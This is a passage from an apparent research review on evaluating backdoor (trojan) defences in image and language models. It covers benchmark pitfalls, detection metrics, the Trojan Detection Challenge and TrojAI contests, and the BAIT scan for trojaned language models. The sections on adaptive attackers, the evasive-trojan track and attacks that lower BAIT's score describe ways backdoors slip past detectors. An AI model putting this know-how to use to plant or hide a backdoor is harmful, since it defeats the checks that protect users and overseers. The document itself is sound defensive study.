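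Metasift, by contrast, failed on CIFAR-100 and succeeded on ImageNet. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only 12.6% even when the data wasn't poisoned, so the attacks can't explain the low accuracy. Results also depended on the model's architecture. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace reduced the average ASR to about 7% on DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, but only to about 51% on the transformer ViT-B/16.

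Abad and colleagues ran every defence with its default settings, which they consider the only fair option. They acknowledge this probably understates how well several defences can work. The results therefore show that a defence may not transfer to new data without tuning, but they don't show that tuning would fail.

### Setting up a fair comparison

An evaluator first has to set what the attacker and the defender can access, because the amount of clean data alone can change a result. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) tested fine-pruning, which removes neurons and then retrains the model, on networks without a trojan. Accuracy fell by 3.79 percentage points when the defender had 1% of the clean training data and by 0.28 points when the defender had all of it. An evaluator therefore can't compare lost accuracy between papers in which the defender has different amounts of data.

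A fair ranking also compares only attacks that assume the same level of access. Tajalli and colleagues decline to rank their ten attacks on one scale, because an attacker who edits the weights can hide things that an attacker who only poisons data can't. *BackDFL* (2026), a benchmark for models that many parties train together without a central server, applies a similar rule to defences. It leaves out two defences that change how the parties train, because the defender it assumes can't do that.

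The next step is to train many clean and trojaned models, each with its own random seed, and to vary the target class. Everything else about the training should be the same, which is easy to get wrong. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known common test bed, with code for 16 attacks and 27 defences. Its models normally train for 100 passes through the data while the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, gradually falls. But for WaNet, BppAttack and the Input-Aware attack, the settings file schedules the first reduction at pass 100, so the rate never falls. Xu and colleagues traced this to the attacks' original code, which used the same schedule in runs of 600 to 1,000 passes.

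They then swapped the learning-rate schedules. With the usual schedule, three repair methods removed the BadNets trojan in all 33 tests. When the learning rate never fell, the same methods removed it in only 15 of 33. BadNets would have looked much harder to remove, although the trigger and defences were unchanged.

Training thousands of models is expensive, so some evaluators will want to reuse existing ones. *Odyssey* (2020) describes a collection of over 3,000 clean and trojaned models. Anyone who uses such a collection still has to check that its clean and trojaned models were trained the same way.

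#### Matching accuracy and attack success

Using the same poisoning rate for every attack doesn't make the attacks equally strong. At 5% poisoning on CIFAR-100, Tajalli and colleagues' BadNets model had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% and a benign accuracy of 72.9%, close to the clean model's 73.3%. WaNet had nearly the same ASR, but its accuracy was only 66.8%, so a buyer might reject that model without running a detector. Adap-Patch had an accuracy of 70.9% and an ASR of 66.7%. Raising the poisoning rate doesn't always raise the ASR, either. On CIFAR-10, Adap-Patch's ASR was 92.2% at 0.3% poisoning and 30.1% at 5%.

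The evaluator should therefore set limits before running any defence, such as an ASR of at least 90% and an accuracy within one point of the average clean model, and should report how many models missed them. With BackdoorBench's original settings, for example, three of Xu and colleagues' 11 WaNet models had an ASR below 90%. Deliberately weak trojans, like those of Riaz and Yu, belong in a separate comparison.

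Unless an attack is also tested without a defence, a defence can get credit for stopping an attack that never worked. In Abad and colleagues' ImageNet tests, the AdvDoor attack had a success rate of at most 0.07% with no defence, so even a defence that left the model unchanged would appear to have stopped it.

#### Setting thresholds and running the tests

Evaluators should set a detector's threshold using clean models that are not in the test set, because choosing it on the test models makes the detector look better than it will be in use. If the threshold is the highest score among n clean models, a new clean model from the same source has a 1 in n + 1 chance of exceeding it. A 5% false-positive rate therefore requires 19 clean models, and a 1% rate requires 99.

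Repair methods have settings that raise the same problem. ANP prunes neurons that react strongly to small changes in their weights, and BackdoorBench sets the number to prune by checking the ASR on test images. A real defender couldn't do this because they don't have the trigger. When Xu and colleagues switched to a rule that never uses the ASR, the accuracy that a nearly clean model lost after ANP rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points.

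Evaluators should test every defence against every attack on the same models, but most large comparisons have gaps. Wu and colleagues report 11,492 of the 15,360 possible results for 12 attacks, 16 defences, five poisoning rates, four architectures and four data sets. They also left out methods that were hard to reproduce or had too many settings. Some of Abad and colleagues' ImageNet runs stopped after 10 or 24 hours without a result. If a defence tends to crash or time out on the hardest cases, its average covers only the easier ones, so evaluators should count those failures as results.

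The last step is to report how uncertain the results are. Abad and colleagues used ten trojaned models to test Neural Cleanse and two other detectors. Even if a detector catches all ten, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is 69% to 100%. They also repeated one BadNets experiment ten times for each of their other defences. Accuracy was stable for most of these defences, but ASR varied a lot between runs for more than half. Because the defences share the same models, the evaluator can compare two defences model by model, which is usually more precise than comparing their averages.

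### Choosing the outcome

What counts as a good result depends on what the defence is for.

| Task of the defence | Main outcome | What else a reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a model has a trojan | AUC, and the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate | Number of clean models behind the false-positive rate |
| Find poisoned training pictures | F1 | Poisoning rate, and the ASR after retraining on what is left |
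| Find triggered inputs | Detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate | Delay per input |
| Remove the trojan | Remaining ASR and lost accuracy | Accuracy lost in each class, and by a clean model |

For model-level detection, AUC summarises how well the scores separate trojaned models from clean ones across all thresholds, but a buyer uses only one, usually a strict one. Suppose one detector scores half of the trojaned models above every clean model and can't distinguish the other half from clean ones. Another shifts the scores of all trojaned models up slightly, so that clean and trojaned scores form two overlapping bell curves. Both can have an AUC of 0.75, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, the first catches about half of the trojaned models and the second catches fewer than 9%. Contest organisers sometimes report another measure alongside AUC. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI)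 Final Report* lists both AUC and cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes, in its tables.

F1 suits a search for poisoned pictures because these are usually a small minority. It combines precision P, the share of flagged pictures that are poisoned, with recall R, the share of poisoned pictures that the defence flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A defence's F1 score depends on the poisoning rate, even when its detection rate and false positive rate stay the same. Suppose a filter screens 50,000 pictures and flags 90% of the poisoned ones and 2% of the clean ones. If 10% of the set is poisoned, the filter flags 4,500 poisoned pictures and 900 clean ones, and F1 is 0.87. If 1% is poisoned, it flags 450 poisoned pictures and 990 clean ones, and F1 drops to 0.46. Readers therefore can't directly compare F1 scores from papers that used different poisoning rates.

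A high F1 also doesn't mean the remaining data is safe. In the 1% case, the filter leaves 50 poisoned pictures behind, about as many as Chen and colleagues needed for their attack on a much larger face data set. To check, the evaluator has to retrain the model on the filtered data and measure the ASR.

The abbreviation FAR can also stand for either of two error rates, and a reader who confuses them will compare missed attacks with false alarms. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) uses it for the false acceptance rate, the share of triggered inputs that the detector misses. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) uses it for the false alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that the detector flags.

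### Measuring what a repair costs

Researchers usually measure the harm a defence does by how much the model's accuracy drops, but part of that drop may have nothing to do with the trojan. Xu and colleagues therefore run the same defence on a "twin", a model with the same seed and training but so little poisoned data (at most ten images) that it doesn't learn the trojan. In their BadNets tests on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 1.01 points in the trojaned models and 0.13 in the twins. SAU, a method that makes the model unlearn adversarial changes, lowered it by 1.39 points in the trojaned models and 2.70 in the twins. Since SAU harmed the nearly clean twins more, the accuracy loss it causes can't come only from removing a trojan.

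The twins also explain some apparent gains in accuracy after repair. With the faulty WaNet schedule, three repair methods raised the twins' accuracy by an average of 1.84 points, because the repair supplied training that the models had missed. With the corrected schedule, the same methods lowered it by 0.78 points. Xu and colleagues read 48 papers that proposed defences and cited BackdoorBench, and concluded that two of them relied on such results to claim no loss of accuracy. The error has little effect on how defences rank against a single attack, since they all start from the same model, but it does affect comparisons of lost accuracy across attacks.

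Overall accuracy can also hide damage to individual classes. If one class in 100 loses 50 points and the others don't change, overall accuracy falls by only half a point. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, found losses of this size. On CIFAR-100, ANP lowered a BadNets model's overall accuracy by 1.91 points but its accuracy on the target class by 52. The repair method D3 cut an Input-Aware model's ASR to 0.05% and raised its overall accuracy by 0.72 points, yet the worst-affected class lost about 25 points. In 36 of their 48 combinations of data set, attack and repair, the target was never the worst-affected class, so checking the target alone isn't enough.

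A low ASR straight after a repair may not last. Song and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which a repair suppressed trojans that later came back. An evaluator who claims that a defence removed a trojan should try to revive it, for instance by training the repaired model further.

### Why one stealth score doesn't work

Averaging an attack's results across defences can hide large differences in risk. Suppose a detector catches 10% of the models with trojan A and 90% of those with trojan B, and a repair leaves A with an ASR of 5% and B with an ASR of 90%. If evasion is measured as the share of models the detector misses and the ASR that remains after repair, A averages 47.5% and B averages 50%, so the two look about equally stealthy. But A is a much greater risk to a buyer who rejects flagged models and repairs none, while B is the greater risk to a buyer who repairs every model.

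Existing combined scores have the same weakness. BackdoorBench's defence effectiveness rating (DER) is

DER = ½ [max(0, drop in ASR) − max(0, drop in accuracy) + 1].

A defence that cuts the ASR from 100% to 50% without harming accuracy has a DER of 0.75. A defence that cuts the ASR from 100% to zero but lowers accuracy by 50 points has the same DER, even though that loss of accuracy would make most models useless. The formula also counts any gain in accuracy as zero, so it hides the artificial gains on WaNet.

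Abad and colleagues scored defences by how consistent their ASR is across data sets. Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB scored especially well, even though the first two had badly damaged the ImageNet models and PDB had failed on ImageNet altogether. Measuring footprints doesn't solve the problem of comparing attacks either, because measurements in the inputs, features and parameters often rank attacks differently.

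#### An AUC near zero

A lower value on a detection measure does not always mean more stealth. In *Game of Trojans* (2024), the MNTD detector had an AUC of zero on trojaned image classifiers made to evade it, meaning that every trojaned model scored below every clean one. MNTD flags high scores, so the attack did evade it. But a defender who flagged low scores instead would separate the two groups perfectly, with an AUC of 1.

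The least detectable trojan by this measure has an AUC of 0.5, and an AUC of 0.1 is as revealing as one of 0.9. A defender may not know which way the scores will move, but can flag any model whose score is unusually high or low compared with clean models. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a similar risk in a detector for language models. The detector compares a model with a smaller one that predicts its output, and raises an alarm when they disagree too much. If the smaller model has learned the same trojan, the two may agree unusually well, and a detector that flags only disagreement may miss the trojan.

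An attack can be detectable even when a detector's AUC is 0.5. If half of the trojaned models score above all the clean ones and half score below, the AUC is 0.5, but a two-sided test detects every trojaned model. Plotting the scores would reveal this pattern. The evaluator should also use separate models to decide whether high or low scores indicate a trojan, because choosing whichever direction gives the higher AUC after seeing the results pushes the AUC above 0.5 by chance.

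*Game of Trojans* includes a harder test, in which the defender retrains the detector after seeing the attack. The retrained detector's performance still fell significantly. If its AUC is near 0.5, this is better evidence of stealth than an AUC of zero for the original detector.

### When trojans are rare

Most tests use roughly equal numbers of clean and trojaned models, whereas a buyer may expect very few trojans. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 models are trojaned, and a detector catches 90% of trojaned models with a false-positive rate of 5%. It flags 90 of the 100 trojaned models and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only about 15% of its alarms are correct. In a test with equal numbers of clean and trojaned models, about 95% of its alarms would be correct.

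The false-positive rate matters most here, as the table shows for the same detection rate of 90%.

| False-positive rate | False alarms among 9,900 clean models | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 495 | 15% |
| 1% | 99 | 48% |
| 0.1% | About 10 | 90% |

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) lists this mistake, the base-rate fallacy, among the common pitfalls of security research. Stefan Axelsson warned about it in 2000, in work on detecting computer intrusions. Erbacher found that the warning had little effect, that most machine-learning detectors still raised false alarms in about one in 100 harmless cases, and that only rare exceptions lowered the rate to one in 1,000.

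Some researchers have tested detectors on sets of models in which trojans are rarer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues ran their two detectors on 55 models, five of them trojaned, and measured the area under the precision-recall curve. Unlike ROC AUC, this measure depends on the share of models that are trojaned. The detectors scored 0.97 and 0.96, which is very good, but 9% of the models were trojaned, and precision would be lower if only 1% were.

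An alarm can be useful even when most alarms are false. In the example, an alarm raises the chance that a model is trojaned from 1% to 15%, while a pass lowers it to about 0.1%. If the buyer added a second detector with the same error rates and acted only when both raised an alarm, 77% of the models flagged by both would be trojaned, assuming the detectors' mistakes are independent. But if both react to a class that is naturally easy to reach, they will often flag the same clean models, and the second detector will add little.

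An evaluator needs many clean models to show that a detector has a low false-positive rate. If the detector raises no false alarms on about 300 clean models, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. To be equally confident that it is below 0.1%, the evaluator needs about 3,000 clean models with no false alarms.

### Attackers who know the defence

A static test uses trojans designed without considering the defence. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and can choose or design a trojan to evade it. Suppose a detector catches 95% of models with each of four kinds of trojan and 10% of models with a fifth. Its average detection rate is 78%, but an attacker who knows these results will use the fifth kind, and the detector will catch only 10% of that attacker's models. A static test therefore overstates how well the defence works, even if the attacker invents nothing new.

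Small changes to an attack can defeat a detector. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) varied how intensively the attacker trained the trojan, and one detector's accuracy fell from 100% to 0% on one data set. *TED-LaST* (2025) explains that attackers can also evade detectors of triggered inputs, including STRIP, by making triggered inputs resemble ordinary ones on the quantity the detector measures.

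There is also a theoretical reason to expect this. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) concludes that, under very general assumptions, no detector can work against every attack without knowing something about the attacker. It recommends that tests let the attacker adapt to the defence but not the other way round. That order is right for deciding whether to rely on a defence. A test of whether an attack is stealthy, however, should also let the defender respond, as the retraining test in *Game of Trojans* does. Reports of either kind of test need to state which side adapted last.

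According to Abad and colleagues, only about 58% of defence papers consider an adaptive attacker. They add that testing against one isn't enough, because a defence can also fail against simple attacks. When they ran the Incompatibility Clustering defence on CIFAR-100, the old and plainly visible BadNets attack still had an average attack success rate of 93.8%.

Surviving an adaptive attack is strong evidence for a defence only if the attack was strong. A report of the test should therefore describe what the attacker knew (the defence's method, thresholds or clean data), how many versions they tried, and how much compute they used. It should also give the ASR and benign accuracy of the adapted trojans, since evading a defence can lower them. For example, the model that evaded MM-BD lost about two points of accuracy. If the adapted attack does no better than the ordinary one, the most likely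 explanation may be that the researchers designed it badly.

### A reporting checklist

Abad and colleagues recommend several of these items, including repeated runs, running times and results without an attack. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) gives a similar list for models that several parties train together.

- State what the attacker can change and what the defender can see, including the amount of clean data.
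- Give the architecture, data set, training schedule and poisoning rate, and confirm that clean and trojaned models had the same training.
- Give the number of models, seeds and target classes, and say how many models failed to learn the trojan.
- Report benign accuracy and ASR before any defence runs, and say whether the ASR includes pictures that already belong to the target class.
- Say which models and pictures set each threshold, and whether anyone used the trigger to choose a setting.
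- Show the result of every defence on every attack, including crashes and timeouts.
- For detectors, report AUC, the detection rate at a stated false-positive rate, and the share of correct alarms at a realistic share of trojaned models.
- For filters, report F1 with the poisoning rate, and the ASR after retraining.
- For repairs, report the remaining ASR, the overall and worst-class loss of accuracy, and the loss on a clean model.
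- Describe the adaptive attack, the effort behind it and who moved last.
- Give confidence intervals, running times and the hardware, and publish the code and the score of each model.

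## What blind detection contests have shown

In most of the tests described so far, the researchers who built a detector also trained or chose the models they tested it on. They knew which models were trojaned and could adjust the detector until it found them. A blind contest removes that advantage, because the organisers train the test models and keep secret which ones are trojaned. The organisers can also include trojans designed to be hard to find. Two contests have tested detectors this way on a large scale: the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2022 and TrojAI, a US government programme that published its final report in January 2026.

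### The Trojan Detection Challenge

*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) reports that 193 teams joined the contest and 70 submitted entries. The first round had four tracks and the final round had one.

| Track | What teams had to do | Networks from the organisers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Decide which networks contain a trojan | 3,000, half trojaned | AUC |
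| Target-label prediction | Name the target class | 2,000, all trojaned | Accuracy |
| Trigger synthesis | Mark the trigger's position and shape | 2,000, all trojaned | Overlap with the real trigger |
| Evasive trojans | Train 200 trojaned networks that detectors miss | 600, all clean | Highest AUC of three detectors (lower is better) |
| Final round | Detect trojans made with a leading evasive method | 1,000, half trojaned | AUC |

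In the first three tracks, the networks classified handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs, or the photographs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Every attack had a single target class. The triggers were patches or random patterns blended over the whole picture, though the trigger synthesis track used only patches. Teams in the detection track learned from 1,000 labelled networks, practised on another 1,000, and competed on the last 1,000. The rules barred them from training more trojaned networks, so that teams with more computing power wouldn't have an advantage. The organisers relied on the teams' honesty and checked the winners' code.

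The table shows the test scores in per cent.

| Track | Best baseline | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 73.7 | 99.98 | 99.96 | 99.5 |
| Target-label prediction | 55.7 | 98.6 | 96.2 | 95.5 |
| Trigger synthesis | 6.6 | 28.4 | 28.1 | 11.1 |
| Evasive trojans (lower is better) | 73.9 | 49.3 | 52.6 | 54.2 |
| Final round | 60.3 | 100 | 100 | 99.7 |

Neural Cleanse was the best baseline in every track except evasive trojans, where the baseline was the organisers' own attack. The winning detectors were far better than Neural Cleanse. The detection track's test set had 500 trojaned and 500 clean networks, which makes 250,000 pairs of one trojaned and one clean network. If the organisers pooled all the networks for scoring, the winner, Exness, ranked the clean network as more likely to be trojaned in only about 50 of those pairs.

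The winners were much worse at finding the trigger. That track was scored by intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and real patches divided by their combined area. The winning entry scored about 28%, the same as a prediction of the right size that covers 44% of the real patch. Perfect scores may not have been possible, because a trojaned network can also respond to patterns the attacker never intended. But the organisers had trained these networks to ignore incorrect triggers, which should have reduced the problem. A buyer could use the winning methods to reject a model and identify the target class, but not to reliably find where the trigger goes.

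Even a trigger found in the right place may be hard to interpret. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* reports results from a 2024 contest in which teams tried to reconstruct 16 triggers from one ImageNet classifier. The organisers showed the reconstructions to 100 people and asked them to identify each one from eight options. With the method that had the second-highest average, 92% of people recognised a clownfish patch but only 5% recognised an elephant-skin texture, fewer than the 12.5% expected from guessing.

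### When the trojans were harder to detect

In the evasive track, teams trained digit classifiers to the organisers' specifications, which gave the trigger and target class for each network. The attack success rate had to be above 97%, so teams couldn't evade detection by submitting networks that had failed to learn the trojan. The track's CodaLab page, *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022), lists a limit of five submissions a day during practice and five in total on the test set, which restricted how far teams could tune their entries to the test set.

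The organisers scored each entry with three detectors. MNTD, which trains a classifier to recognise trojaned models, was trained on the submitted networks. The other two used fixed rules, one based on accuracy and one on specificity, which is how well the network ignores patterns other than the real trigger. The best detector had an AUC of 94.1% against ordinary trojans and 73.9% against the organisers' evasive baseline, which reduced the differences between trojaned and clean networks. The leading entry, by a team called Di Tang, lowered the AUC to 49.3%. Mazeika and colleagues believe this was the first time anyone had completely fooled MNTD when it was trained on the trojans it had to detect.

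The organisers acknowledged that the scoring was flawed because it rewarded teams for pushing the AUC of the two fixed detectors below 50%. A defender can beat chance with such a detector by reversing its scores, so a highest AUC of 49.3% doesn't mean that all three detectors were close to guessing. The organisers say the winning entries still beat the baseline after allowing for this, but they give no corrected scores.

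For the final round, the organizers trained 1,000 digit classifiers using the method of a team called NJUST. They sometimes call it the winning method, but NJUST had the second-best score. The existing detectors did poorly on these networks. Neural Cleanse had an AUC of 60.3%, MNTD 49.8%, and ABS, another method that searches for triggers, 49.0%. Two teams separated the trojaned and clean networks perfectly, and one of them was Di Tang, who had also led the evasive track.

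This is strong evidence that a trojan can evade well-known detectors and still be easy for a new one to find. It doesn't show that attackers will always lose, because NJUST designed its trojans to evade the detectors in the evasive track, not the ones that teams later entered in the final. The final also covered only small digit classifiers and one way of hiding the trojan.

### TrojAI and the NIST leaderboard

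IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced the TrojAI program in 2019 and started it in 2020. It paid several research teams to build detectors, and outside teams could also enter. NIST ran the tests and, for most detection rounds, split the models into three sets. It published the training set, used a secret test set for the leaderboard, and kept a secret holdout set to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test set.

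Teams sent their detectors to NIST as self-contained software packages, and NIST ran them without an internet connection. NIST did not send the test models to the teams because someone could then have found trojans by inspecting the models by hand, and the programme was meant to produce automatic detectors.

According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, the programme produced 19,264 models in 27 collections, about half of them trojaned. The early rounds used image classifiers. Later ones covered text, object detection, malware, network traffic, language models, and agents that learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning). The table shows some of the report's AUCs for the two main approaches, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis feeds statistics of a model's weights to a classifier trained on clean and trojaned models. The trigger-inversion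 column shows the best team's results, while the weight-analysis column shows results from one team's method.

| Task | Date | Test models | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 | Not given |
| Image classification | February 2021 | 288 | 0.93 | Not given |
| Sentiment of text | March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 | Not given |
| Object detection | February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
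| Reinforcement learning | July 2023 | 238 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Malware detection | November 2023 | 120 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic | February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Language models | April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 | Not given |

The task changed from round to round, so these scores don't show steady progress. Scores from a small number of test models are also imprecise. If six of the 12 language models were trojaned and a detector caught all six, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would still be 54% to 100%.

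NIST first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the detector gave to the correct answer. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69, and the target for early rounds was 0.345, equivalent to giving the correct answer a probability of 71% every time. One mistake with 99.9% confidence adds 6.9 to the total before averaging. In August 2020, a detector from Indiana University had an AUC of 0.71, better than chance, but a cross-entropy of 6.19, about nine times the score from always answering 0.5. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to avoid such penalties, so NIST later made AUC the main measure.

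Two late rounds tested methods for repairing trojaned models instead of detecting them. For a trojaned model, NIST defined a repair's fidelity as the share of the ASR it removed multiplied by the share of accuracy the model kept. A weak repair and a damaging one can have the same fidelity, a problem shared by BackdoorBench's combined score. On image classifiers, simple pruning scored 0.52. A method that corrects the network's internal activations scored 0.94 according to the report's text and 0.97 according to its table.

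The report describes trigger inversion as slow but arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models. Weight analysis is usually faster and works best on small models when the defender has similar models for comparison. Testing all the models took about ten minutes in one malware round but 34 hours in the object-detection round. Methods that worked on images often failed on text, and adapting them took considerable work. The report concludes that removing a trojan completely without harming the model is still unsolved.

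### Learning the collection instead of the trojan

A detector can do well in a contest by learning a difference between the clean and trojaned models other than the trojan itself. Suppose the organisers train every clean model for 50 passes through the data, and give the trojaned models ten more passes to insert the trojan. If the extra passes make the weights larger, a detector that measures only the size of the weights could separate the two groups perfectly. But it would wrongly flag a clean model that had been trained for longer.

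In the Trojan Detection Challenge, the organisers made each trojaned network by training a clean one further. The Exness team trained simple models on simple statistics of each layer's weights, which worked well on three of the four data sets. In the final round, the IUB team scored 100% with a neural network that took the weights directly as input. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that it may be difficult to insert a trojan without leaving a large mark on the weights, which would be good news for defenders. But the extra training itself could have left the mark. Giving some clean networks the same extra training without a trigger would help to distinguish these explanations, but the organisers report no such test.

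TrojAI's evaluators had a similar problem when they made many models by fine-tuning a single public one. A detector could subtract the original weights and look for anything odd in the difference, which made detection much easier. The evaluators therefore trained models from scratch where they could, each from different random weights, but this was too expensive for the language models. A buyer can use the same subtraction method only if they know which model the supplier started from.

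*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* also describes tests in which detectors from each of three image-classification rounds were run on models from the other two. One team's detectors for December 2020 did well on that round's models but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. Another team's detectors worked on a wider range of models with each round. The poor results show that a high score on one collection of models is a weak predictor of the score on the next, but they don't prove that a detector relied on the training recipe, because the trojans also differed between rounds.

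Another analysis examined how a model's properties affected the accuracy of 14 good detectors from February 2021. The number of training passes shifted their accuracy by more than four percentage points on average, while the architecture shifted it by about half a point. This suggests that the detectors were sensitive to how the models were trained. However, the evaluators hadn't controlled the number of passes, and they had about 300 models to represent some 900 million possible combinations of settings. Their account of how the share of training examples with the trigger affects detection is also inconsistent. They describe trojans with a higher share as harder to detect in the analysis, but list those with a lower share as harder to detect in the conclusion.

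The organisers tried to make detectors more general by supplying fewer training models. The first round had 1,000, while some later ones had just one clean model and one trojaned one. But after the network-traffic round of February 2024, which had 48 training models, NIST created another version in March with 384. The detectors that the evaluators checked did about as well on the holdout set as on the test set, so the teams had not learned the test answers through repeated submissions. But all three sets in a round came from the same process, so the holdout results can't show whether a detector learned that process. On the *Results* page of the leaderboard's documentation, NIST warns that the scores apply only to the data set tested and don't indicate a detector's general quality.

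### How contest models differ from other models

Contest organisers also choose which models to include. TrojAI's evaluators wanted accurate models that were hard to fool with adversarial examples, because false alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. A badly trained clean model that keeps confusing two classes can look trojaned. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* had 28,235 leftover models, more than the programme used. According to NIST's catalogue entry, some had missed the criteria for accuracy or ASR, and others were extras. A buyer who checks models of mixed quality from a public repository may therefore get more false alarms than the contest scores suggest. Trojans are also likely to be much rarer there than in the contests, so a larger share of the buyer's alarms would be false.

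For a round on models that answer questions about a text, the evaluators required trojaned models to score above 0.75 on a measure of attack success. To test weaker trojans, they later ran the detectors on some of the rejected models, most of which scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The median drop in AUC was less than 0.05, a much better result for defenders than Riaz and Yu found for weakened trojans in images. For language models, four detectors had an AUC of 1.0 on the original test set, where every trigger had an attack success rate above 95%, but the worst of the four did little better than guessing on 12 models with weaker trojans.

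The contests also don't show whether detectors can find trojans whose target classes all behave alike, as in all-to-all attacks. Every trojan in the 2022 challenge had one target class. TrojAI's image classifiers had up to four triggers, each with one target class. The programme's report describes no all-to-all attacks on image classifiers, so its high AUCs are not evidence that the same detectors would catch one.

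## Looking for trojans in language models, which have no fixed list of classes

Most of the detectors described so far repeat a test for every class. Researchers can adapt them to a language model that sorts film reviews into "positive" and "negative", but not easily to one that writes its own text, because the attacker's target can then be any sentence. LLaMA2-7B generates each token from a vocabulary of 32,000, so a seven-token target is one of 32,000⁷ possible sequences, or about 3 × 10³¹. Neural Cleanse would need a separate search for each sequence, and MM-BD would need a separate margin.

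### Triggers and targets made of text

Triggers in language models can also take more forms than triggers in images. *Lethe* (2025) distinguishes single fixed phrases, sets of separate triggers, and hidden conditions such as a topic or a grammatical structure. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) adds short strings scattered across a conversation and the act of fine-tuning the model. A detector that searches for one phrase is badly suited to most of these.

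In the simplest attacks, the target is a fixed sentence. In others it is a policy, a way of behaving that produces different text for each prompt. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) gives three examples: complying with any harmful request, slanting the sentiment of an answer, and writing code that an attacker can exploit. The ASR is harder to interpret for a policy because a model may do some of these things without the trigger, so evaluators also need the false trigger rate, the share of prompts without the trigger that produce the same behaviour. In one set of trojaned models, about 88% of the programs written with the trigger were insecure, compared with about 15% of those written without it.

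Natural language complicates the search even when an inspector can list the possible answers. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) describes a method that needs sample prompts for every response the attacker might have chosen. The method also has to exclude words that lead to a response for ordinary reasons. For example, "magnificent" correctly pushes a review classifier towards "positive", so that effect is not evidence of a trojan.

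When the inspector can't list the possible answers, one option is to search for the trigger and the target together. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adapted five existing search methods to do this and tested them on 122 models, where their average AUC was only 0.61. The search is hard because words are difficult to change in small steps, and because one wrong token early in an answer can change everything after it. In one test, four of the methods settled at a loss of about 4.5, while the real trigger and target had a loss of 0.1.

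### Recovering the attacker's sentence

BAIT, Shen and colleagues' own method, searches for the attacker's target sentence rather than the trigger. It relies on a side effect of how language models learn. Suppose that 1% of the training answers are poisoned and all of them start with the same few odd words, which also start one in 100,000 of the clean answers. Then the attacker's sentence follows in 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00001), or 99.9%, of all training answers with that opening. A model that has learned these frequencies should finish the sentence when given its opening words, even without the trigger.

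Shen and colleagues prove a lower bound based on this reasoning. With 1% poisoning and a trojan that produces a full ten-token target with probability 0.8, each correct next token should have an average probability of at least 0.78. The proof assumes that the trigger and target never occur in clean training data. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that real models can fall below the bound. A network could in principle also check for the trigger before every token, so the idea needs testing on real models.

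The scan works as follows:

1. Take 20 ordinary prompts and start the answer to each with the same token.
2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token across the prompts.
3. If one token is clearly ahead, add it to the answers. If a few are close, look one step further and choose the one with the most confident continuation. If the probabilities are widely spread, give up on this starting token.
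4. Continue for up to 20 tokens, then average the probabilities of the tokens chosen. This average is the Q-score.
5. Repeat for every token in the vocabulary, and flag the model if the highest Q-score is above 0.9.

The look-ahead in the third step matters because 20 prompts give only a rough average. In one trojaned model, the target began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the scan gave "are" a probability of 0.26 and "have" 0.17, so a scan that always took the most probable token missed the trojan. Looking ahead one token was enough to recover the sentence, because "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", while the most probable token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17.

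On the same 122 models, BAIT's average AUC was 0.98. It also perfectly separated clean from trojaned models in a test on 20 larger models, and it won TrojAI's language-model round. BAIT needs only the probabilities of the next token, not the weights. Shen and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to put trojans into three closed models, and BAIT flagged all three, although the service revealed only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. The scan takes longer for models with larger vocabularies. It averaged about five minutes for LLaMA2-7B and 40 minutes for Gemma-7B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens.

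Shen and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about BAIT. In one test, the attacker trained the model to break the link between the target's words when the trigger was absent. This lowered the Q-score to 0.89, just below the threshold, but the attacker had to alter 40% of the training examples, and the model's score on clean prompts fell by a third. The matching clean model had a Q-score of 0.35, so a buyer with a lower threshold could still have caught this attack. In another test, the attacker used 20 paraphrases of the target. With 10% poisoning, the Q-score fell to 0.53, but the trojan worked only 49% of the time. With 20% poisoning, the trojan worked 91% of the time, and BAIT caught it.

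BAIT is much less useful against a trojan that teaches the model a policy, such as writing insecure code, because the model writes a different program for each prompt and there is no single sentence for the scan to recover. BAIT can also miss unusual triggers. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), it raised no false alarms on clean models but failed to flag models whose trigger was a property of the whole input rather than a phrase.

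### Sleeper agents and simple probes

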